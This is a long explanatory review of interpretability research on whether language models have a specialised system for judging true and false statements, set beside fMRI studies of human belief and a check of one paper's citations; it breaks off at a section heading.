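# Do language models have a separate system for judging true and false? Functional specialisation in transformers and how the claim is tested

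## What the claim says and what would count as a separate truth system

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of these networks do what. They study, among other things, whether models show functional specialisation, meaning that some parts contribute much more to one kind of task than to other tasks of similar difficulty, much as neuroscientists assign speech or face recognition to particular areas of the brain. One task that might have specialised parts is truth judgement, which means deciding whether a statement is true or false.

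In the introduction to *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) write that transformers are "believed to activate distinct regions selectively", and that this supports the interactions behind informed decisions, including true-or-false judgements. They make this claim just after a comparison with neurons in the human prefrontal cortex, and offer it as background, with five citations, not as their own finding. In their experiment, they look for single neurons that favour correct answers over incorrect ones.

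Li and colleagues do not define "region", and a transformer, unlike a brain, has no tissue that could contain one. Shuffling the neurons within a layer while keeping their connections would not change the model's outputs. At most, "region" can mean an identified set of parts, whether a range of layers, some attention heads or some neurons.

### The parts of a transformer

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

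*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the process from the standpoint of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, then works on each token separately, and the hidden units inside that block are the MLP neurons. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the whole layer as a sum:

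new vector = x + a + m

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer. The attention term a depends on the vectors of this token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward term m depends only on x + a at this token. Since each layer adds to the stream, a late layer can still use what an early one added, unless something in between has cancelled it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The paper also points out a consequence that matters for truth judgements. Because the prediction depends only on that final vector, the model must have moved all the relevant information into it by the end.

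### Four steps from statement to verdict

To answer "The city of Paris is in France. True or false?" without guessing, a model has to read the statement, recall where Paris is, compare the recalled fact with the stated one, and produce an answer word. These steps describe the task, and the model does not necessarily have a separate mechanism for each.

Reading mostly means assembling meaning across tokens. When a name spans several tokens, early attention heads combine them at the last one. In the usual account of recall, which Hochman and colleagues summarise, early feed-forward blocks then add facts about the named thing to the residual stream at the name's last token, and later attention heads retrieve the fact that the rest of the sentence requires.

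Hochman and colleagues then tested which layers recall needs. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let the name pass through only a few chosen layers. At the layers in between, they substituted the vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They searched for sets of layers that produced the answer "German" but no longer did so if any layer was removed. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models with about eight billion parameters each, these sets mostly ended in the early-to-middle layers. They usually held several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts a second, deeper set could also produce the answer. So even recall, the best-studied of the four steps, is not confined to one place in the model.

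Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model makes the comparison by contrasting the word it was about to predict with the word that actually appears. They trained a single-layer transformer on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. In the trained model, the subject adds its expected attribute to the residual stream and the stated attribute subtracts itself. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than a false statement does.

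Transformers also contain a normalisation step that rescales every vector to a standard length. In a true sequence, this step enlarges what remains after the cancellation, so a straight boundary can separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no such boundary exists at the attribute token.

This toy model learned only to predict the next token. Tracking truth helped with this because when the first attribute was correct, the second was too. One weight matrix handles both recall and comparison, so the model distinguishes true from false without a separate component. It is a hypothesis that large models work the same way, but Ravfogel and colleagues report experiments on pretrained models that support it.

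In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, that shows the last step, choosing the answer word. Their prompt gave two worked examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the residual stream. Then they copied the saved vectors into the Chicago run, one token position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

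Swaps had a marked effect in three places. The first was the city name, which is consistent with reading and recall. The second was the end of the statement and its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark suspect the model stores whether the statement is true. The third was the final token of the prompt, where the stream already decodes into words such as "true".

A specialised part could sit at any of the four steps, and the claim means something different in each case. A part that handled recall would be a memory for facts, and removing it would hurt the completion of "The city of Paris is in" as much as the answer to the true-or-false question. A part that produced the answer word might play no role if the question asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead. Almost every task needs the parts that do the reading. Only a part that does the comparing comes close to what people would mean by a separate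 system for judging true and false.

### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

A researcher can show a model "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" and compare its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each statement. This comparison tests for a truth signal, which is something inside the model that varies with whether a statement is true. It cannot identify which parts of the model are used to judge truth, because the model performs the same task on both statements.

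A test for a separate truth system has to keep the statement fixed while changing the task. The researcher gives the model "The city of Paris is in France" once as plain text and once with a request to say whether it is correct, then looks for parts of the model that contribute more in the second case. The claim about distinct regions concerns this contrast between reading and judging, because a region that activates "selectively" for true-or-false judgements should do less when the model isn't asked to judge.

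Most experiments measure the difference between true and false statements instead. Marks and Tegmark left out the worked examples when they later mapped the truth signal, to avoid priming the model to consider truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, point out that other well-known studies also didn't ask the model to judge the statements. They compared the two conditions directly by giving the model the Paris sentence and many others, both as bare statements and with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer" after it.

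For each condition and layer, they found the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements. For simple factual statements, the directions from the two conditions were nearly perpendicular, whereas different wordings of the request to judge gave closely matching directions. When they ended both prompts with the same punctuation mark, the result still held in the layers where the signal emerges.

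Asking a model to judge a statement changes the truth signal considerably. But Poulis and colleagues did not test which heads or neurons produced the change, and the same ones could write a different signal for a different prompt.

Comparing a model's activity when it judges statements with its activity when it only reads them could miss a real truth system. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that a model may compare statements with facts whenever it reads them, so the system could be equally active in both conditions. The opposite error, mistaking other parts for a truth system, is at least as likely. A request to judge adds words and turns the text into a question, so parts that handle questions in general would also stand out. A fairer baseline would ask something else about the same sentence, such as whether it names a city. That question also takes a yes or no answer,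 but the answer does not depend on whether the sentence is true.

### Four grades of the claim

"Language models have a truth system" can mean at least four things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Readable: researchers can read a truth signal from the model's activations.
2. Used: the model's answers depend on that signal.
3. Selective: the parts that carry the signal matter more for truth judgements than for other tasks of similar difficulty.
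4. General: the same parts serve truth judgements of every kind.

Researchers usually test for the readable grade with a probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, trained to predict a label such as true or false from activations alone. Poulis and colleagues use a standard probe that multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true.

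A probe will use anything that correlates with truth in its training examples, including the words themselves. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, guards against this by applying the probe at the full stop in pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so any difference in the model's activations there must come from computation in earlier layers.

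A probe can detect a signal that the model may not use. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. They can shift the activations for a true statement towards those for false statements and check whether the probability of answering "True" falls. They can also use ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or a substitute value, and check which tasks the model does worse on.

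The claim of "distinct regions" first becomes informative at the selective grade. A model might use a truth signal but compute it with parts it also needs for translation, arithmetic and grammar. Ablating those parts would ruin its truth judgements along with many other abilities, so a drop in true-or-false accuracy alone is weak evidence of a separate system. The experiment also needs comparison tasks and a measure of how much harm any ablation of that size would do.

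In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) study how models grade texts. They set to zero the parts that a model shares between two ways of giving a verdict, then test the model on judging tasks and knowledge questions. They compare the damage to knowledge with the effect of removing an equally large random set of parts, because zeroing several feed-forward blocks in the middle of a network damages the model whatever those blocks do.

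A selective part might still handle only one sort of truth. Checking "The city of Paris is in France" takes recall and checking "37 + 15 = 52" takes calculation, so a model could use different machinery for each. Li and colleagues' sentence covers true-or-false judgements without restriction, so it is most naturally read as claiming the general grade, and it requires at least the selective one.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for calling something inside a model a belief partly overlap with these grades. Accuracy roughly matches the readable grade, use matches the used grade, and uniformity, which requires the same representation across subject areas, is similar to the general grade. They also require coherence, meaning that a belief should stay the same when a statement is rephrased and should be consistent with logically related beliefs. They have no criterion for selectivity and don't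 need one, since the parts of a model that hold a belief could also have many other functions.

### Why a truth direction is not a region

Much of the research reports a truth direction, a single direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction consists of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the residual stream. All of them can differ from zero, so finding a truth direction does not necessarily identify a specific location in the model.

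An example with two numbers shows the difference. Suppose two true statements give the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two false ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The sum of the two numbers is 4 for the true statements and 2 for the false ones, so it separates them. The first number alone does not, because it is 3 or 1 for true statements and 2 or 0 for false ones, and no cut-off divides them. The second number fails in the same way, so the signal is in the combination of the two numbers and not in either one alone.

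The residual stream also spreads information across the model, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) therefore treats a direction in the stream as global, even when researchers found it from the activations of one layer. Many heads and feed-forward blocks can write along the same direction, and their contributions can oppose each other. Across fourteen small models, Vicidomini found that attention contributed more than the feed-forward block at the layer where the truth signal was easiest to read. One layer later, the feed-forward contribution opposed that signal.

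Erasing a truth direction is therefore a different experiment from ablating a region. Erasing the direction removes a signal but leaves every head and neuron running. Ablating a region removes some of the parts that might write or read the signal, and the remaining parts can still use the direction. A direction could still help researchers find a region if a few heads wrote most of the signal and did little for other tasks, but they would have to measure both for each part.

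## Checking the comparison with the human prefrontal cortex

Before making their claim about transformers, Li and colleagues make one about people. They write, with four citations, that neurons in the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex activate selectively during certain mental operations, such as "evaluating the truthfulness of particular events". A dedicated truth area in the human brain would not prove that language models have one too. But the comparison makes the claim about transformers sound much more plausible, and neuroscientists who study truth judgement have already faced many of the experimental design problems that arise with language models.

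The prefrontal cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer behind the forehead. Anatomists name its areas by position: dorsal means upper, ventral means lower, lateral means towards the side of the head, and medial means towards the midline. So Li and colleagues are referring to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex, while most findings on truth judgement concern its inner side.

### Brain scans of people judging statements

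Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of nearby neurons. The absolute signal means little, so researchers subtract the signal in one condition from that in another and look for areas where a difference remains.

*Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study of this kind by Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2008). People in the scanner read statements about their own lives, mathematics, geography, religion, ethics, word meanings and general facts, and judged each one "true", "false" or "undecidable". The ventromedial prefrontal cortex gave a stronger signal for statements they called true than for those they called false.

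True and false sentences can differ in ways other than truth, such as how familiar they sound. *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (Harris, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) addressed this by scanning fifteen committed Christians and fifteen nonbelievers as they judged statements. Half the statements were religious, such as "The Biblical God really exists". The two groups gave opposite answers to these, so the wording could not explain a difference that appeared in both groups. The other half were statements that everyone would answer alike, for example about Santa Claus. Both groups showed more signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they answered "true", on both kinds of statement. People took slightly longer to answer "false" (3.95 seconds against 3.70), but the analysis accounted for response time.

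This is a good control, and few experiments on language models have anything like it. But the result applies to firm convictions, because Harris and colleagues kept only statements that online respondents had rated at the extremes of a belief scale, and they dropped seven people whose answers in the scanner did not fit their declared religious views.

The direction of the effect is also easy to misread, because the ventromedial signal in the 2009 study fell below its resting level when people judged statements, and fell further when they answered "false". Bruns and colleagues report the same pattern for the 2008 study and for their own. The medial prefrontal cortex is active when a person lies in the scanner with nothing to do, and its activity falls during many different tasks. Rejecting a statement reduces activity in this area more than accepting one does, which is quite different from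 showing that neurons "selectively activate" to evaluate truth.

### Separating truth from certainty

People may be more certain of their answer when they call a statement true, and the 2008 study did not measure certainty. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, separated acceptance from certainty by offering four answers: "Definitely", "Possibly", "Possibly Not" and "Not at all". Comparing the two positive answers with the two negative ones isolates acceptance, and comparing "Definitely" and "Not at all" with the two hedged answers isolates certainty.

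Fourteen adults judged 56 statements. No area was more active when they accepted a statement than when they rejected one. Activity did vary with certainty in several areas, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the caudate, a structure deep in the brain that is active in reward tasks. These medial areas lie higher up than the one in the Harris studies, so the result doesn't show that the earlier studies mistook certainty for belief. The sample was also small, and participants accepted 64% of the statements, which left fewer rejections to compare. Many statements were obscure. One gave the temperature in El Paso on a particular day in September 2000, which participants could hardly have done more than guess.

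In a study by Gerchen and colleagues (2024), participants had to choose whether each statement was true or false, then rate how certain they were. The statements covered facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition. The study found the ventromedial effect again, but the strongest effect was in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and tracked uncertainty.

Bruns and colleagues, from the same group, then asked 27 people to judge 120 short statements about personality, such as "I am lazy", along with similar statements about a close friend or relative and about Angela Merkel. Both effects appeared again. On average, participants were 75% certain of the statements they called true and 70% certain of those they called false, so certainty was confounded with the answer. During the decision, the dorsomedial cortex was more active for "false" than for "true", but Bruns and colleagues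 suspect that this only reflected the greater uncertainty of the "false" answers.

| Study | More signal for "true" | More signal for "false" | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2008) | Ventromedial prefrontal | Left inferior frontal gyrus, anterior insula, dorsal anterior cingulate, superior frontal gyrus, superior parietal lobule | "Undecidable": more in the anterior cingulate, less in the caudate |
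| Harris and colleagues (2009) | Ventromedial prefrontal, left superior frontal gyrus, lateral occipital cortex | Superior frontal sulcus, an area beside the central sulcus | Not tested |
| Howlett and Paulus (2015) | None | Dorsal anterior cingulate, precuneus and some other areas | Certain: medial prefrontal, caudate, posterior cingulate, middle temporal gyrus and others |
| Gerchen and colleagues (2024) | Ventromedial prefrontal; during reading also dorsolateral prefrontal, left superior parietal, left frontopolar | Temporal pole | Uncertain: dorsomedial prefrontal |
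| Bruns and colleagues (2025) | Ventromedial prefrontal and neighbouring medial areas | None during reading; dorsomedial prefrontal during the decision | Uncertain: dorsomedial prefrontal |

Four of the five studies found the ventromedial effect, which is decent agreement for this kind of work. But the four come from only two research groups, and the one study from outside them did not find the effect. The Mannheim studies also differ on timing. Gerchen and colleagues saw a stronger difference during the decision than during reading, while Bruns and colleagues saw it only during reading. Bruns and colleagues suggest that people can judge a three-word statement before they are asked whether it is true. That is plausible, but they also describe their analyses as likely underpowered.

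The brain areas associated with judging a statement false mostly differ from one study to the next. The anterior insula, for example, appears in the 2008 results, but Harris and colleagues found it in 2009 only by relaxing their statistical threshold.

Both areas that Li and colleagues name appear in the results of these experiments. Gerchen and colleagues saw more dorsolateral activity when people read statements they later called true. Bruns and colleagues did not, and they suggest that longer statements simply put more load on working memory. In Howlett and Paulus's experiment, the dorsolateral cortex was more active for statements that evidence could settle, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, than for statements like "Life has no meaning". Participants also took longer over the testable statements, averaging 6.1 seconds compared with 3.9 for the others, which also fits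 a role for the dorsolateral cortex in holding and manipulating information.

The role of the inferior frontal gyrus, which makes up most of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, is less clear. In the same experiment, part of the left gyrus was more active when people rejected an untestable statement and less active when they rejected a testable one. If this area registered falsehood itself, its response should not reverse depending on the kind of statement.

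All five studies compare "true" answers with "false" answers given during one task, so they cannot show which areas judging needs beyond those needed for reading. Most experiments on language models have the same limitation. A study by Han and colleagues, summarised by Bruns and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. It contrasted "believing" with "thinking", using adjectives that described either the participant or a celebrity, and found more activity during believing in the left anterior insula and the adjoining inferior frontal cortex. Among the scanning results, this is probably the best support for the part of Li and colleagues' sentence about the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, though the participants judged people's characters rather than statements of fact.

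Researchers disagree about whether people judge truth whenever they read. Bruns and colleagues followed every statement with the prompt "This statement is true", because earlier work by Wiswede and colleagues suggested that people evaluate truth only when the task puts them in an evaluative mindset.

### Why activity does not identify the mental process

Suppose that the ventromedial effect is real and has nothing to do with certainty. It still would not follow that this area judges truth. Neuroscientists call that step reverse inference, because it argues backwards from activity in an area to the process that a person is carrying out. Bayes' rule shows what the step depends on:

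P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

An experiment measures P(activity | process), the chance that a brain area is active when people carry out a process. Inferring the process from the activity requires P(process | activity), which also depends on how often the area is active for other reasons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve judging truth, and that half of all tasks involve judging truth. If the area is active in only 10% of the other tasks, activity there raises the probability that a task involves judging truth from 50% to 89%. If it is active in 60% of the other tasks, the probability rises only to 57%. The 80% figure is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the area is active in other tasks.

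Researchers have linked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to many other tasks, including processing reward, the value of options in a choice, emotional importance and thinking about oneself. Harris and colleagues admit that their interpretation relies on reverse inference, and that few brain areas are selective enough to justify it fully. They suggest that true statements may have more personal relevance or reward value than false ones, and add that nobody should expect any region to serve only belief and disbelief.

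Bruns and colleagues could test one of these alternatives, self-relevance, directly. They compared statements about the participant with statements about other people, regardless of the answer, and found the largest cluster in the experiment, centred on the ventromedial cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate. It overlapped with the area for belief only at the edges. They conclude that belief and self-reference are distinct processes at this level, which counts against the simplest version of the self-relevance explanation.

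However, the study's design cannot rule out reward as an explanation. The study did not record whether participants found the adjectives flattering, and people tend to think well of themselves. Agreeing with compliments and rejecting insults could produce the same difference, even if no part of the brain represents truth.

The evidence for the other areas in the table is similarly mixed. The dorsal anterior cingulate was more active in two studies when people rejected a statement, but it also responds to conflict and error in many other tasks. Howlett and Paulus therefore suggest that it registers a clash between the statement and what the person already believes. This response could help people detect falsehood, but an area that responds to many kinds of conflict is not specialised for truth. More generally, Seitz (2022) argues in *Believing and Beliefs*, a short review, that processing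 beliefs engages widespread circuits, many of which are also involved in valuation, the sense of self and the control of behaviour.

Brain damage could provide stronger evidence, because it removes an area roughly as ablation removes part of a model. Seitz notes that damage to a small part of the brain can disturb how patients form, update and evaluate beliefs. Bruns and colleagues cite a study by Asp and colleagues (2012) which, according to its title, found that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made people more credulous about misleading advertising.

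A loss of scepticism after damage to this area would fit a proposal that the area attaches a "false" tag to ideas a person has taken in, and that people experience the tag as doubt. It is unclear why an area that produces doubt should be less active while people reject a statement, although Bruns and colleagues regard the two findings as consistent. Even a clear loss of scepticism after damage would show only that judging truth uses the area. The same patients might make poor choices in general, since assessing an advertisement involves value as well as belief. To show selectivity, researchers would need patients who can no longer judge truth but can still make other judgements of similar difficulty.

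### The four citations about the brain

Li and colleagues cite four works for their sentence about the brain, and none of them is among the scanning studies above. The closest to truth judgement is a 2021 study in which Jamali and colleagues recorded from single neurons in people. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023), which shares two authors with that study, summarises the recordings. Of 212 neurons, 49 (23%) fired at different rates depending on whether another person's belief was true or false.

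In a typical story, Ned and the participant photograph an apple on a tree. Ned leaves, and the wind blows the apple to the ground. When asked where Ned thinks the apple is, the participant should say that it is on the tree. This answer is correct even though Ned's belief is false, and the participant doesn't have to judge whether a statement is true. The neurons respond to whether a person's belief matches reality, which is related to truth, but they were in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, not in the dorsolateral or ventrolateral areas that Li and colleagues name. A meta-analysis, *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, also finds consistent dorsomedial activity when people represent what others believe, along with activity around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and in other areas. The evidence for dorsomedial involvement therefore comes from more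 than one experiment, but it concerns reasoning about other minds.

Jamali and colleagues then applied the same test to language models. They gave the models stories in matched pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, each followed by the same question. They tested whether each number in the model's vectors differed between the two kinds of story. In Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters, 6.3% of the numbers in layer 25 differed significantly, and none did in any layer up to layer 8. Models with at least 12 billion parameters averaged 3.9% in their best layer, and smaller ones averaged 0.6%. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the share of numbers that differed fell significantly in the large models.

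They call this a striking resemblance to the human neurons. The resemblance is looser than that suggests, because a number in the shared residual stream is not much like a neuron in a particular place. In both the brain and the models, the experiment also only compares true beliefs with false ones, so it does not test whether the responsive units have other functions.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2008), another of the four works, studied neurons while showing people pictures so briefly that they only sometimes consciously recognised them. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the neurons fired when people recognised the picture and did not fire when they failed to, even though the picture and its duration were the same. These neurons lie in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the brain and outside the prefrontal cortex. The review links them to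 memory, such as later remembering having seen a picture of Jennifer Aniston.

Later work has found a less sharp difference between how neurons respond to seen and unseen pictures. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, another review, describes an experiment in which many medial temporal neurons still responded to pictures that people said they had not seen, though later and less reliably than to pictures they had seen. Recognising a face is also a different task from deciding whether a statement is true.

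Judging by their titles, the remaining two works are even less closely related to the question. Hubbard and colleagues (2008) trace the evolution of numerical cognition "from number neurons to linguistic quantifiers" (words like "some" and "most"). Gross (2007), in *Neurons for Numerosity*, describes studies in rhesus monkeys that found cells tuned to particular numbers, with a much higher share of them in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex. That would support the general idea that prefrontal neurons can be selective, but the studies have no direct bearing on truth and were not done in humans.

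Jenkins and colleagues (2016) wrote about the neuroscience of honesty and deception. Honesty concerns whether people say what they believe, and someone deciding whether to lie has usually already judged what is true. If a brain area were more active in scans when people lied, that activity could just as well reflect weighing the consequences or holding back the honest answer.

Together, the four citations make a reasonable case that single neurons can respond selectively to abstract things. The recordings of Jamali and Quian Quiroga do not directly support the narrower claim that dorsolateral and ventrolateral neurons activate to evaluate truth, and the other two titles are about different subjects.

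### The five citations about transformers

Only one of the five works cited for the sentence about transformers examines specialisation inside a language model. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) compared the attention heads of BERT, an older Google model, with fMRI recordings from 63 people listening to stories.

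BERT-base has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and each head produces 64 numbers for every token. Kumar and colleagues ran the text of the stories through the model, recorded these outputs and trained a regression to predict the signal in each small patch of cortex from them. They tested the regression on parts of the stories that they had held back. They also measured how much information each head carried about particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. Then they asked whether the heads that were best at a grammatical relation were also the best at predicting a given brain area. They call this correspondence across heads "shared functional specialization".

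They found it to be fairly strong in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, and in the middle frontal gyrus, which is part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It was almost absent in the ventromedial and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the areas that come up most in the truth studies. The model's outputs as a whole did predict activity there, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model and these areas may share meaning, or context that classical grammar doesn't capture.

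The researchers also checked that the grouping of numbers into heads mattered. Two underlying patterns accounted for 92% of the variation in how brain areas weighted the heads. After they shuffled the numbers between heads in the same layer, the first two patterns accounted for only 17%.

This is evidence that parts of a transformer can specialise, and it supports the more general remark with which Li and colleagues introduce their claim. But the specialisation is for grammatical relations. The participants listened to stories, and neither they nor the model judged whether anything was true. "Activate selectively" is also not quite accurate, because every head in BERT computes an output for every token. A specialised head differs from the others in what it computes.

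The other four works are *Brain Network Transformer* (2022), *SwiFT: Swin 4D fMRI Transformer* (2023), *NeuroPath: A neural pathway transformer for joining the dots of human connectomes* (2024) and *Predicting human brain states with transformer* (2024). Judging by their titles, they use transformers to analyse brain data. Such a model may well identify distinct regions, but these would be regions of the scanned brain rather than parts of the transformer. None of the titles mentions language models or judgements of truth.

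The word "regions" may have entered Li and colleagues' sentence this way, though that is a guess. On this evidence, none of the claim's own citations provides experimental support for the part about true-or-false judgements. That part could still be correct, but the support would have to come from experiments on language models.

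## Finding specialised parts in a language model

It helps to know whether a language model has specialised parts for anything before asking whether it has parts for judging truth. Researchers look for specialised parts mainly in two ways. The first, which comes from brain imaging, selects units by how much more they respond to one kind of input than to another. The second, attribution patching, selects them by their estimated effect on the model's answer. Both have produced evidence of specialisation, but the results differ on how much there is and for which abilities.

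### A localiser for language

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by what it responds to rather than by its location. They show a person sentences and lists of non-words, then pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. This kind of contrast between two sets of inputs is called a localiser.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models, in four steps:

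1. Run the model on 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words.
2. Record every number in the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, which makes 131,072 units.
3. Rank the units by how reliably they respond more to sentences, and take the top 1% (about 1,311 units in this model).
4. Set those units to zero, test the model on language tasks, and compare the damage with the effect of zeroing equally many units drawn at random from the rest.

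For the ranking they used a standard statistic, Welch's t:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activations within each set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.7 on non-words. If both standard deviations are 0.5, t is about 11. If both are 5, the same difference gives a t of about 1.1, and the unit ranks much lower.

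After losing its top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the same number of random units. In the ten models tested, removing 0.125% of units lowered scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words or non-words, and more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as human language areas do.

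This is good evidence that the models use these units, but weak evidence that the units are selective for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't show this separation, because a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task posed in words.

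Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the localiser might pick out outlier units, in which case zeroing them would destroy the model's language ability along with everything else. Outliers can have values up to 20 times larger than other units in the same layer, and merely storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model. Ranking units by t gives partial protection, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But an outlier that responds slightly but reliably more to sentences would still rank high, and a random 1% of units would usually not include it.

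### The localiser on reasoning and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two more localisers on ten models trained to follow instructions. The first targets the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that become more active as a task gets harder, whether it is spatial, verbal or mathematical. It compares responses to hard and easy arithmetic. The second targets the brain areas people use for theory of mind, or reasoning about what others believe, want or feel. It compares responses to ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

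A specialised network for demanding tasks should matter more as questions get harder. On a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark with five levels of difficulty, ablating the selected units produced this pattern in only three of the ten models. For theory of mind, four of the ten models' performance on the relevant questions fell more than after random ablation. AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped the models by whether they showed the effect, so the significance tests reported for these models are hard to interpret. They used one benchmark for each ability and tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so larger models might have given clearer results.

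*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two members of the same team, tested this on eleven language models and five models that also accept images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers zeroed the top 1% of units in each model, the bottom 1% or a random 1%. None of the six benchmarks showed a significantly larger drop in performance from zeroing the top units than from both alternatives. On the mathematics benchmark from the earlier study, zeroing the bottom units hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the top ones.

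Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task. If they ranked units by signed differences, as in the earlier study, the bottom units would be those that respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard, and these could well matter for mathematics. Either way, a high rank did not identify the units the task depended on.

Disabling the units chosen with the arithmetic localiser also lowered performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than disabling the units chosen for theory of mind. The first set may simply have been more important for tasks in general.

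The contrasts could have missed specialised parts for reasoning, so these failures do not show that models lack them. Units that perform arithmetic on both easy and hard problems respond to both sets, so comparing the two largely removes those units. The theory-of-mind contrast has only ten stories per set, so chance differences also affect its ranking of units, and a ranking always has a top 1%, even if no unit is specialised.

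The belief localiser could also miss units relevant to judging truth. False beliefs and outdated photographs both misrepresent the world, so a unit that responded to any misrepresentation would be equally active in both sets, and the localiser would not select it.

### Attribution patching

To find out whether a single neuron matters for a task, a researcher can swap its activation between two prompts, as Marks and Tegmark did with whole vectors in the residual stream. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, gives one neuron its value from the second, and measures how far this moves the model from "are" towards "is". Testing every neuron this way in a model with a million neurons takes a million runs for each pair of prompts.

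Attribution patching estimates all those effects at once. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use it to give each MLP neuron i a score:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original prompt − zᵢ on the alternative prompt) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activation, z, between the two prompts. L is how much higher the model scores the original answer than the alternative, here its score for "are" minus its score for "is". The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes as the neuron's activation rises. Multiplying the two factors estimates how much the difference in activation changes L. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network, computes the gradients for all neurons together.

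Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so giving it the singular value should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A second neuron might have the same difference in activation but a gradient of zero. A localiser could still select it because it responds to the contrast, but attribution patching scores it zero because the answer does not depend on it.

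The estimate assumes that the model's response is linear, which may not hold for large changes. Hanna and colleagues therefore use a variant that also measures the gradient at points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues use the simpler formula, then measure the effects directly with ablation experiments.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

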